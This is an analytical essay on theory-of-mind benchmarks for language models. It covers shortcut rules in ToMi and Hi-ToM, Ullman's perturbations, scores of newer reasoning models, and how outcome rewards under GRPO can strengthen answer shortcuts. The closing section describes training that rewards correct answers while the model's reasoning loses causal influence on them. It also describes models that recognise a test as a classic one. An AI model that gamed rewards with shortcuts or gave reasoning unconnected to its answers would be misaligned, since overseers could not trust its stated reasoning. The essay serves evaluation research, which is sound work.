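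Zhong and colleagues report that the two ToMi rules reach 75 per cent overall without tracking beliefs. A program can score that high on ToMi without any shortcut for belief questions, depending on the mix of questions. If reality and memory questions make up half of the items, a program that answers 99 per cent of them correctly and guesses between the two containers on every belief question will score 74.5 per cent. If they make up a third, it will score about 66 per cent. Using Anne's exit as a clue would be a shortcut for belief questions, but it is not among the rules that the audit reported.

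FANToM's "does not provide" rule also applies to questions of fact, such as where Bob lives. Using it with the name rule gives the correct answer on 86 per cent of the items they cover, only one point more than the name rule alone, so the "does not provide" rule probably applies to roughly one in fifteen of those items.

The name rule is a crude way of working out which characters witnessed an event. It probably works because people whose names appear in that part of the conversation are usually there, and people who are there usually hear what the others say. It should fail when the others talk about someone who has gone for coffee, and it cannot be used to answer FANToM's free-form belief questions. It would therefore get no credit under Kim and colleagues' strictest score, although it would under yes-or-no accuracy alone.

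### Who is the outermost character in Hi-ToM?

The Hi-ToM rule looks like the most serious finding, but the phrase "outermost character" is ambiguous. In "Where does Isabella think Emma thinks the pear is?", the outermost character should be Isabella, because her belief contains Emma's. On that reading, the rule is the same as the first-named-leaver rule. The phrase could also mean Emma, who is at the other end of the chain, or whichever of the two left the room first.

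He and colleagues give a story that separates these readings. Five characters are in a workshop with a pear in a red treasure chest. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte and Benjamin then leave without touching it. Aiden moves it to a blue crate and leaves. Isabella then moves it back to the red chest and leaves.

If we ignore what the characters say to each other afterwards, the suitcase is the correct answer both for where Isabella thinks Emma thinks the pear is and for where Emma thinks Isabella thinks it is. A rule that uses the departure of the first character named wrongly gives the red chest for the first question, and one that uses the departure of the last character named makes the same error on the second. Only the earliest-leaver rule, which uses Emma's departure both times, answers both correctly.

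The same problem should come up throughout the dataset. Because He and colleagues choose the names in each question at random, the first of k characters named is also the earliest to leave in only one question in k. In the other questions, the first-named-leaver rule works only if the object was in the same place at both departures. Each character decides at random whether to move the object before leaving, and if the chances are even, the two places will match at most half of the time. In stories where nobody makes claims afterwards, the rule's expected accuracy is therefore at most 75 per cent at second order, 67 per cent at third and 62.5 per cent at fourth, all far below 99 per cent.

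A rule that uses the last character named does no better. Each higher-order question on a Hi-ToM story adds a name at the front, so the last name stays the same and the rule always repeats its first-order answer. He et al. found that the correct higher-order answer matched the first-order one in 30.9 per cent of cases at second order, 20.9 per cent at third and 22.2 per cent at fourth.

The reported accuracy therefore fits only the earliest-leaver rule, which gives the same answers as belief tracking when characters do nothing but leave. This would also help explain the odd result that prompted the audit. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters, so it includes the first character to leave 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a first-order question. In stories without claims, a model could ignore the names, answer with the object's location when the first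 character left, and get at least 80 per cent of the fourth-order questions right.

Even the earliest-leaver rule should give some wrong answers on the full dataset, because half the stories contain deceptive claims. In the workshop story, Aiden then announces publicly that the pear is in a blue drawer. Hi-ToM instructs the model to assume that characters tend to trust anyone who left after they did, and that everyone knows the order of exits. Emma left before Aiden, so she should believe him, and Isabella should expect her to. The correct answer to "Where does Isabella think Emma thinks the pear is?" is now the drawer, but the rule still gives the suitcase.

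If the rule is right on 99 per cent of all third- and fourth-order questions, it can fail on only about 2 per cent of those with claims. Either the claims hardly ever change the answer, or the 99 per cent was measured only on stories without them. Zhong and colleagues don't report the two kinds of story separately. The rule clearly works very well on stories without claims, but its accuracy on the rest of Hi-ToM is doubtful.

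### What the audit can and can't establish

A rule's overall accuracy does not show how well it does on false beliefs, and Zhong and colleagues give no separate figure for those. If 28 per cent of ExploreToM's container questions involved false beliefs, the last-container rule could score 72 per cent while getting all of those wrong and all the others right. The false-belief questions would then be conflict items, and training on them would penalise a model for relying on the rule. Hi-ToM's stories without claims contain no conflict items for the earliest-leaver rule.

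A score averaged over different kinds of item can be badly misleading. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes tests of a three-billion-parameter model that could not track second-order beliefs. The model scored 94 per cent on items that mentioned only one colour, where copying that colour was enough. When an item mentioned two colours, it tended to give the real one and scored 28 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On a test with equal numbers of both items it would have scored 61 per cent, which looks like modest ability.

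That study's test items also put the clauses in random order, and the researchers reported accuracy for each order separately. A model that simply repeats the last colour shows a large gap between the two orders. This comparison protects only against rules that the designers have thought of. It measures whether a model is using those rules, while the audit measures whether a rule *would* work on a dataset.

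A model may not use the shortcut that a flagged dataset allows, so finding out whether it did requires evidence about that model. According to Zhong and colleagues, the discovered rules beat GPT-4o, which had no task-specific training, by more than 10 percentage points on the flagged datasets. Lu and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 69 per cent on Hi-ToM, where the rule supposedly gets about 95. GPT-4o can't have been following that rule consistently, or it would have scored higher.

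Passing the audit means that nobody found a sufficiently good rule. Zhong and colleagues call the four unflagged datasets "shortcut-free", although they acknowledge in their limitations that undiscovered shortcuts may remain. They also write that language models find 80 per cent of simple shortcuts, but this figure is hard to interpret because calculating it properly would require a complete list of the shortcuts. Repeating the search three times helps if the language model misses rules at random, but not if it misses the same rules each time.

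Hi-ToM passed a check for one shortcut but contains another. In earlier datasets, the correct answer was always among the last two containers, or the only two, in a story. Hi-ToM uses more containers to avoid this pattern, and the paper reports where the correct answers appear in the text. The four quarters of the stories contain 28.7, 27.2, 18.8 and 25.3 per cent of them, so choosing answers from a fixed position would help little. This check could not have detected a rule based on departures, because such a rule doesn't need the answer to be in a fixed position.

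### Are questions about intentions safer?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions requiring only tracking, such as those about beliefs, are more prone to shortcuts than questions about intentions, which require further reasoning. All four datasets flagged by the audit are in their tracking-only group, while the four unflagged datasets all include questions about intentions or similar mental states. Flagging four of the eight datasets at random would produce this split with a probability of 1 in 70.

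A plausible reason is that when a program tracks who saw what, the events in the story determine the correct answer, and a short rule can reproduce that answer if the events follow a narrow enough pattern. The events don't determine a person's intention in the same way. Someone who moves a banana to another cupboard could be hiding it or tidying up, so a model needs more than the banana's location to decide.

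But the comparison is between whole datasets, which differ in many other ways. Programs assembled the stories in ToMi, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, whereas language models wrote OpenToM's, which may be more varied. The unflagged datasets also contain tracking questions, about where characters think objects are in OpenToM and about beliefs and knowledge in ToMATO. If belief questions were prone to shortcuts whatever the story, the audit should have flagged these datasets too, unless such questions made up too small a share of them to affect the result.

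The audit may also be better at finding shortcuts for tracking than for judging someone's attitude. A rule like "name the last container" is easy to think of and takes a few lines of code. A shortcut for judging attitude might depend on dozens of words with pleasant or unpleasant associations, which is much harder to state as a rule. Checking features such as option length and word overlap might not catch it either.

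The evidence supports the narrower claim that tracking questions often have simple shortcuts when the stories contain few kinds of event. To find out whether the question type itself matters, researchers would need to audit belief and intention questions about the same stories and report the results separately. ToMATO would be a good place to start because it includes both kinds of question about conversations produced in the same way.

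## Small story changes that make models fail

A researcher can test whether a model is following a shortcut by making a small edit to a story, called a perturbation, and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should. The best-known experiments of this kind tested models trained mainly on ordinary text rather than on theory-of-mind datasets, though that text probably included material about Sally and Anne.

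### What the models may have read

False-belief stories have appeared in papers and textbooks for four decades, so any very large collection of text probably contains many of them, along with explanations of the right answers. Establishing what a particular model learned from is much harder. OpenAI has not published the training data of its GPT models, and *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders therefore can't measure how much test material the data contains. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) considers it likely that GPT-4's training data included theory-of-mind tasks from earlier studies.

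Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test items from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Newer models sometimes identify the type of test they are given. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports reasoning traces that include remarks such as "this is a classic example of a false belief test".

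Having seen a test doesn't guarantee a good score on it. BIG-bench includes a set of questions about whether one statement follows from another, for example whether "Ann thinks that there is milk in the kitchen" follows from "John knows that Ann thinks" so. GPT-4 got 43 per cent of these right in Shapira and colleagues' tests, when always giving the more common answer would have scored 63 per cent. (Whether this particular set was among the leaked items is unknown.)

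Writing new stories doesn't remove the problem either. Shapira and colleagues compare a story about a bottle of beer labeled "wine" to one about a hard drive that holds audio files but is labeled "video files". The objects differ, but the sentences serve the same purposes in the same order. A model that had learned this pattern from other stories could complete both without having seen either.

### Kosinski's forty tasks

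The psychologist Michal Kosinski released the preprint *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* in February 2023 and published a revised version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes the tasks, which are of two types, with 20 of each.

In an unexpected-contents task, a container has the wrong label. For example, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. An unexpected-transfer task has the same plot as the story of Sally. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work, and then John comes back.

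The model continues an unfinished sentence, such as "She believes that the bag is full of", and the experimenter reads off the probability of each continuation. In the preprint, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent, and gave "basket" 98 per cent for where John thinks the cat is. Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93 per cent of the tasks, which he compared to the performance of nine-year-old children. Shapira and colleagues reran his code and got 85 or 87.5 per cent, depending on how they counted one borderline answer.

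They also objected that the preprint contained only false-belief stories. Without true-belief controls, a model could answer every question about Sam correctly by repeating what is written on the label. It could also always predict that the character will make a mistake. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* repeats this second point, which is an old objection to false-belief tasks.

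Kosinski's 2024 version is much stricter. Each task consists of a false-belief story, three matched true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four, with the two objects or places swapped. The reversals help detect a model that outputs "popcorn" only because bags often contain popcorn. A model must get all eight stories right to solve the task, so guessing between two answers on each story would succeed about once in 256 attempts.

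Kosinski tested 11 models this way. The older ones solved no tasks. The version of GPT-3.5 that had scored 93 per cent in the preprint solved 20 per cent, as did a slightly later version. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, which he compared to the performance of six-year-olds. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) cites his figure of 90 per cent for GPT-4 on the unexpected-contents tasks. Given its overall score of 75 per cent, this implies 60 per cent on the unexpected-transfer tasks.

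The drop from 93 to 20 per cent is so large partly because all-or-nothing scoring magnifies modest error rates. If mistakes on the eight stories were independent, a model that got 82 per cent of individual stories right would solve 20 per cent of the tasks. On the same assumption, GPT-4's 75 per cent would correspond to about 96 per cent of individual stories. The results under the strict rule still show that GPT-3.5's near-perfect score depended on leaving out stories in which the character knows the truth.

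### "She looks inside"

A true-belief control has to tell the reader that the character knows the truth, and the words that do so can become a cue. Kosinski's comprehension check for the story about Sam shows how this could work. Sam cannot see inside the bag in the false-belief story, but in the check she opens it and "looks inside". The model then has to complete a sentence about what she can clearly see there, and GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 100 per cent.

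A model could answer the check question and the belief questions correctly by naming the contents if the text says that the character looks inside, and otherwise naming what is on the label. This rule would also pass a true-belief control in which Sam opens the bag and looks inside before anyone asks what she believes. Swapping popcorn and chocolate wouldn't expose the rule, because it doesn't depend on particular foods. The phrase saying that Sam looks inside is what makes the story a true-belief control, but it could also be the cue that a model uses to pass it.

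In other controls, the cue would have to be a different phrase. If a friend tells Sam the truth, for example, it could be "tells her". A model trained on enough text could learn several such phrases, since English has fairly few common ways to say that somebody found something out. To test whether a model responds to what the character knows or to one of these phrases, an experimenter has to convey the same knowledge in a less common way.

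### Ullman's eight changes

The psychologist Tomer Ullman did this with the stories about Sam and John within weeks of Kosinski's preprint. Ullman kept Kosinski's set-up and model and made four changes to each story. The last two columns below give the probability of the answer that was correct in the original story, which should fall sharply after every change. The first of these columns is for a sentence about what the character believes. The second is for a less direct sentence, about what Sam, who was delighted to find the bag, loves eating or where the character will look.

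| Story | Correct answer | Old answer, belief | Old answer, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam, original** | chocolate | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | not chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she believes told her it was popcorn | popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% | 63% |
| **John, original** | basket | 98% | 98% |
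| Both containers are transparent | box | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, not *in* them, and John looks around | box | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | box | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | 99% | 54% |

In the version with transparent containers, a glass chest replaced the basket, so the equivalent of the old answer "basket" is "chest". Ullman found that the error persisted when he added that John looks carefully around the room, and when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail was sticking out of the box.

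Only one of the sixteen answers to changed stories was correct, the indirect one about the transparent bag. Even that one was fragile. Ullman had reported it as an error in an earlier version of the paper, and he later traced the difference to an accidental double space in the middle of the story, which has no bearing on what Sam believes.

The question about Mark is especially revealing because answering it requires no knowledge of glass or telephones. Mark put the cat in the box himself. The edited story includes a line that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which might hint that somebody moved the cat again, but that would be an odd reason to conclude that Mark thinks the cat is back in the basket.

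These errors rule out some procedures but don't show which one GPT-3.5 was using. The "looks inside" rule predicts all four errors about Sam, because she doesn't look inside the bag in any of the changed stories. The rules "name what the label says" and "the character is wrong" also predict all four. Naming the food that comes last in the text doesn't fit, since that food is popcorn in the original, in the transparent-bag story and in the one where Sam can't read. For the cat, always naming the place where John first put it fits every error. The rule that people look where they last saw the thing doesn't fit, because it predicts that Mark will look in the box.

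### More stories and more models

Ullman reported only one story for each change, and any single story could be unusual. Shapira and colleagues therefore applied his changes to Kosinski's other stories wherever they made sense, and added true-belief versions of the unexpected-contents stories. The resulting set, Adv-CSFB, has 183 examples. They tested 15 models on it and five other tasks, with the following results.

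| Task | What the model has to judge | Always the most common answer | Best of 15 models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriangleCOPA | feelings and motives of moving shapes | 52% | 96% | 94% |
| SocialIQa | motives and reactions in everyday situations | 36% | 86% | 79% |
| ToMi | locations and beliefs about them | 56% | 81% | 70% |
| Epistemic reasoning | what follows from statements about knowledge and belief | 63% | 63% | 43% |
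| Adv-CSFB | Kosinski's stories, true-belief versions and Ullman's changes | 32% | 79% | 75% |
| FauxPas-EAI | whether somebody said something they shouldn't have | 55% | 74% | 74% |

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Shapira and colleagues' work is still useful because it shows how much an average score can hide. When a model had to answer every question about a faux pas story correctly, the best score fell from 74 to 27 per cent, below the 30 per cent from always giving the most common answer. On ToMi, GPT-3.5 scored 70 per cent overall but 46 per cent on false-belief questions.

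GPT-4's 75 per cent on Adv-CSFB is an average of very good and very bad results. On the unexpected-transfer stories, its accuracy on belief questions depended on the type of change:

| Version of the story | GPT-4 | An earlier model, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Kosinski's original | 97.5% | lower |
| Somebody tells the character about the move | 83.3% | lower |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 68.8% | 93.8% |
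| "On" instead of "in" | 0% | 71.4% |
| Transparent containers | 0% | 66.7% |

There were only 73 of these stories, so each row rests on perhaps a dozen. But guessing between two containers would give a score of about 50 per cent, so a model doesn't score zero by chance. It must have given the classic answer every time, or nearly every time with a few unusable replies. Text-davinci-002 may have scored higher than the newer model simply because it had a weaker tendency to give the classic answer, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that the newer model had lost an ability.

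The unexpected-contents stories help to separate two of the rules that fitted Ullman's results. Most of the models did well on the true-belief versions, in which the label is correct, and a model that always presumed the character was wrong would have failed those. But a model that always named what the label says would have passed them. It would also have failed when the bag was transparent, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually did, with both scoring 18.8 per cent according to Pi and colleagues. Shapira and colleagues suggest another explanation for the good scores, that the correct contents usually came last in the text.

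True beliefs did cause errors in transfer stories. In one of Shapira and colleagues' examples, Natalie puts a ring in box A and stays in the room while Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness" the move. That detail comes from the famous version of the story, in which the character is away when the object is moved.

### Should one failure outweigh twenty successes?

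Ullman anticipated the complaint that he had picked out a few odd cases from a generally good record. His reply was that failures should count for more than successes. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Anyone who works out beliefs by a general procedure will still get them right after edits that the procedure can handle.
2. Ullman's edits are of this kind. Even young children understand that people can see into open containers and can learn from somebody they trust.
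3. GPT-3.5 got the original stories right and most of the edited ones wrong.
4. So GPT-3.5 was not using a general procedure, and its successes need another explanation.

He compares this to multiplication. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to average these results and give it over 99 per cent for multiplication, because a memorised table would have produced the same pattern.

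A little probability makes the reasoning clearer. Let G be the hypothesis that the model uses a general procedure, and M the hypothesis that it has learned the pattern of the famous stories. The evidence from a result R is the ratio

P(R | M) / P(R | G)

A pattern-follower and a general reasoner would both almost certainly succeed on a familiar story, so the likelihood ratio for each success is about 1, and twenty successes still leave it at about 1. If a pattern-follower would fail an edited story 90 per cent of the time and a general reasoner only 5 per cent, one failure favours the pattern-following hypothesis by 18 to 1.

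The numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on its second premise, that a general reasoner would rarely fail. The more often it would fail, the weaker the evidence from a failure. Suppose the edit also requires an inference about plastic that a model good at reasoning about beliefs would miss 40 per cent of the time. The general reasoner's failure rate then rises to 43 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 2 to 1. Repeating the edit in other stories adds little evidence if the same missing inference causes every failure.

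Ullman concedes something close to this about changing "in" to "on", saying that the error could come from a failure to understand the scene. He also argues for starting from scepticism, because people readily see minds where there are none. In the formula, that means giving G a low probability before looking at any results. Someone could accept this separate argument and still think that the edits prove less than Ullman claims.

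Kosinski had argued that either language models that pass the tests have theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it and psychologists should reconsider using them. Ullman thinks that one can reject both options, even for a future model that passes every variation. When we judge a mind, we also consider what we know about how it produces its behaviour. A child has read far less than a language model, and we have other reasons to think that children's minds work like our own. The same test result can therefore be good evidence that a child has theory of mind but poor evidence that a model does.

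### A missing inference or a missing phrase?

Pi and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were failing because they missed an inference. They took 14 of the transparent-container stories and spelled out, one at a time, the steps a reader normally fills in. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Each model answered every version of every story 20 times.

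| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| It is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| It is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She looks carefully at it, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads, looks, and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |
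| She reads, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so ignorance of the word is an unlikely cause. Adding that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat, but both models still chose the label more than half the time. Adding that she recognises the contents produced a large improvement, but only for GPT-4.

The last two rows are controls that test whether the extra sentence helped by putting more text between the label and the answer, or by drawing attention to Anna's mind. "Recognises what it says" adds just as much text but left GPT-4 at 27 per cent. "Visualises what is inside" also draws attention to Anna's mind but recovered only about half of the improvement.

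Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was missing the step from looking at something to recognising it, which fits the data well. They also think that it was doing more than superficial matching, since their stories were no closer to Kosinski's wording than the ones it had failed. This second conclusion is shakier. "Looks at the container and recognizes what is inside" may not resemble Kosinski's false-belief story, but it does resemble the usual way of saying that somebody has discovered what a container holds. A model that followed the "looks inside" rule might well treat it as the same cue. "Visualises what is inside" also helped, which could be a sign of this, because visualising something is not a way of finding out about it. One could test the idea by conveying Anna's knowledge without any of these words, for example by having her laugh at the mistake on the label.

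How much a failure reveals about theory of mind also depends on which inference the model misses. Knowing that light passes through clear plastic is physics, so a failure there would be little evidence about theory of mind. But knowing that a person who looks at ice cream will realise that it is ice cream is, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge, arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. Their experiment therefore identifies GPT-4's error more precisely, but gives little reason to think the error lies outside theory of mind.

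### Misleading wording and human mistakes

Ullman later co-wrote a review, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), that takes several of these objections seriously. The three researchers accept that an edited story can require abilities other than theory of mind, such as physical reasoning or keeping track of a longer text, which they call auxiliary demands. As models improve, experimenters need more elaborate edits to make them fail, which makes it harder to tell whether a failure is due to theory of mind or to an auxiliary demand.

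A story's wording can also mislead models. A child watching a puppet show sees the whole scene and decides what to attend to, whereas a reader gets only the details the writer chose to mention and normally assumes they matter. In one story from Shapira and colleagues' set, a hard drive holds audio "yet, confusingly" is labeled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label before she reads it. Hu and colleagues point out that "confusingly" leads the reader to expect somebody to be confused, although the correct answer is that the engineer believes her boss. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes this worse, because it encourages them to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant.

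People may make the same mistakes. Ullman called his alterations trivial without testing them on people, and Hu and colleagues report that when Strachan and others tested people in 2024, the people also did worse on the altered stories. The models did significantly worse than the people, but a perfect score is still the wrong standard of comparison. If one person in five misreads a story, a model's mistake on it doesn't show that the model lacks an ability people have.

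Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two different questions. The first is whether a model attributes the same mental states as people do when it reads about the same actions, and the second is whether it does so by the same computation. Kosinski's results bear on the first question and Ullman's on the second, so both can be right. Hu and colleagues think evaluations should aim at the second, and illustrate why with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a mark on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching the mark. A robot programmed to raise an arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot will pass, but nobody should conclude from this that the robot recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

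Hu and colleagues recommend stating each test's auxiliary demands, adding control conditions for them, and comparing models with people's measured performance. One control for the transparent bag would be to ask separately whether somebody standing in front of it could tell what it contained. If a model said yes but still answered that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, it would have failed on the belief. With the same invented failure rates as before, that failure would again favour pattern-following by about 18 to 1.

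Of the eight changes, asking about Mark has the least need for such controls because it adds almost nothing to the story. GPT-4 still got nearly a third of Shapira and colleagues' questions of this type wrong. This seems to be the best evidence from that period that models relied partly on the pattern of the classic story. The scores of zero on transparent containers are more striking but harder to interpret.

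The strictest tests are useful even when they mix several abilities. Hu and colleagues note that a company planning to use a model where a misunderstanding could hurt somebody may reasonably want the model to cope with awkward stories, whatever the reason for failing them.

### What happens when the alterations are published

A perturbation is most useful as a test before models have been trained on it. Ullman declined to publish a large set of variations or a program to generate them, because developers could train a model on them without the model learning anything general. He added in a footnote that his paper was probably "shooting future researchers in the foot", and apologised.

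Hu and colleagues call the problem "training away". They imagine a machine that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Its score rises as somebody adds each entry it was missing, but it is still looking up answers. Developers of commercial models can train them on questions that users send in, so even an unpublished test may end up in the training data once somebody has used it. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing openly available models that nobody is updating.

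When newer models pass an altered story that fooled earlier ones, there are at least two possible explanations, and the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The models may have become better at working out beliefs, or their training data may now include that alteration and discussion of it.

### Models from 2025

De Haan and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by writing new stories based on the principles behind Ullman's changes. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, all reasoning models, trained to write a reasoning trace before answering. They also tested Claude with reasoning switched off. People graded each answer together with its explanation, giving full credit if both were right and half credit if the explanation came close or the model corrected itself when asked why. The table gives the average for the two questions on each story.

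| Change | Claude | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box with a wrong label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Character can't read | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Friend tells the truth about the contents | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Character wrote the label | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Transparent containers, object moved | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
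| "On" instead of "in" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Phone call about the move | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the changes that made GPT-3.5 fail no longer cause much trouble. Claude got everything right in five of the seven stories when it wrote out its reasoning, and averaged 0.70 on the same five without it. De Haan and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning makes models more robust to unusual wording, not that it gives them a new kind of social understanding. That reading is plausible, but it rests on only one story per change. The new stories also follow the outline of Ullman's stories quite closely, so training on his paper could still have helped.

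Some of the remaining errors may reflect problems with the questions more than with the models. In the case where the character can't read, GPT-5 lost its credit on a question about which way a driver will turn at a road sign. The sign shows the way to Leiden, but the driver can't read it, and the story doesn't give enough information to tell which way he will turn.

The last two failures about moved objects need the same caution. Adu puts a flower *on* a chest and leaves. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. On the intended reading, Adu can now see the flower on the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because this is obvious only to somebody who can picture the scene. But Ullman's version says that John looks around the room, while the new story leaves this out and says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. A careful reader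 could answer that Adu will look on the chest first, and nobody has reported how people answer.

Claude's reasoning trace gives some support to the less charitable explanation. In it, Claude calls the story "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look where he left the flower, without considering whether the flower is in plain view. If models had simply learned the approved answers from Ullman's variations, which have been public since 2023, we would expect to see those answers on stories like this one, but every model gave the classic answer.

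A larger set of results suggests the same pattern. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from a 2025 paper by Hyunwoo Kim and others, *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, including scores on a paraphrased version of ToMi. The models are slightly older, but the results give separate scores for false and true beliefs.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
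|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

The reasoning models have higher averages than GPT-4o, and some look nearly perfect on false beliefs. But o1-preview got only 36 per cent of the true-belief questions right, 44.5 points below GPT-4o. A model that attributed a false belief to everybody would score 100 per cent on the false-belief questions and zero on the true-belief ones, and o1-preview's results lean towards this pattern.

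Raising the reasoning effort setting of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to high increased its false-belief score by 37 points and lowered its true-belief score by 37 points, so its average didn't change. The extra reasoning made the model more likely to say that somebody was mistaken. More effort did improve o1's true-belief score, from 37 per cent at the lowest setting to 49 per cent at the highest.

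## How rewarding correct answers can favour a shortcut

The models in those tests had learned mainly from ordinary text. Training a model directly on belief stories gives it another way to acquire a shortcut, even if every answer in the training data is correct. The argument runs as follows:

1. The reward depends on the final answer and its format, whatever method the model used to reach the answer.
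2. On the training stories, some surface rule that the model already uses now and then is right more often than its current attempts at belief tracking.
3. Training makes a way of answering more common if it is right more often than the model's other ways of answering.
4. So training makes the model use the rule more and track beliefs less.

This argument is about a model that currently tracks beliefs poorly, which is presumably the reason for training it. A model that tracked beliefs perfectly would answer every question correctly, so no rule could score higher.

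### What the reward measures

Zhong and colleagues used a typical outcome reward. For a response y, it is

R(y) = R_format(y) + R_accuracy(y)

R_format is 1 if the response puts its reasoning and its answer between the required markers, and 0 otherwise. R_accuracy is 1 if the extracted answer matches the correct one, and 0 otherwise. A correctly formatted response that gets every character's beliefs wrong but ends with the right container scores 2 in total, the same as a perfect one. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that rewards of this kind are reliable if the checking program is, but carry no information about which steps helped.

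The best objection to premise 1 is that rewarding good answers should also indirectly select for good reasoning. This requires the answer to follow from the reasoning, which it may not. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle with outcome rewards. They cut its reasoning traces off early and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. The influence of the reasoning on the answer fell in 19 kinds of puzzle, and in 18 it was close to zero by the end of training. It rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

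A low score on this measure shows that accuracy can improve even when the answers depend little on the written reasoning. It doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because the model could have worked out the answer properly before writing anything.

### From rewards to advantages

GRPO expresses its comparison with the group's average as a number called the advantage. For response i in a group of G, it is

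Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ, where μ = (1/G) Σ Rⱼ and σ = √[(1/G) Σ (Rⱼ − μ)²]

Rᵢ is that response's reward, μ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. The sums run over all G responses. Training changes a response's probability in proportion to its advantage, so a response with a negative advantage becomes less likely. The full method also limits how much one update can change the model, and can add a penalty for differing from the original model. Zhong and colleagues turned this penalty off for their text-only models.

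Once every response follows the format, the format point adds 1 to each reward and to the average, so it cancels out and only correctness matters. If the responses are then all right or all wrong, every Rᵢ equals μ and the question has no effect on the model.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a rule is right on 95 per cent of training questions and wrong on the other 5 per cent, the conflict items. The model uses the rule in 98 per cent of its responses and belief tracking in the remaining 2 per cent. Belief tracking gives the correct answer 60 per cent of the time on both kinds of question. The model writes eight responses to each question.

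On a conflict item, a response is right only if the model tracks beliefs and succeeds, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012. The share of all groups that contain at least one such success is

0.05 × (1 − 0.988⁸) ≈ 0.005

On an ordinary question, a response is wrong only if the model tracks beliefs and fails, with a probability of 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. The share of groups containing at least one such failure is

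0.95 × (1 − 0.992⁸) ≈ 0.06

| Question | Responses in the group | Share of all groups | Effect on tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | all eight right | 89.1% | none |
| Ordinary | at least one tracking failure | 5.9% | discourages it |
| Conflict | all eight wrong | 4.5% | none |
| Conflict | at least one tracking success | 0.5% | encourages it |

Nearly all the groups in the second and fourth rows contain just one tracking failure or success. For a lone success, μ is 1/8 and σ is √7/8, so its advantage is (7/8) / (√7/8) = √7, or about 2.65. Each of the seven wrong responses gets about −0.38. A lone failure gets about −2.65, and each of the seven right responses gets about 0.38. The two advantages are equal in size, but the failures occur about 13 times as often, so the net effect is to discourage tracking.

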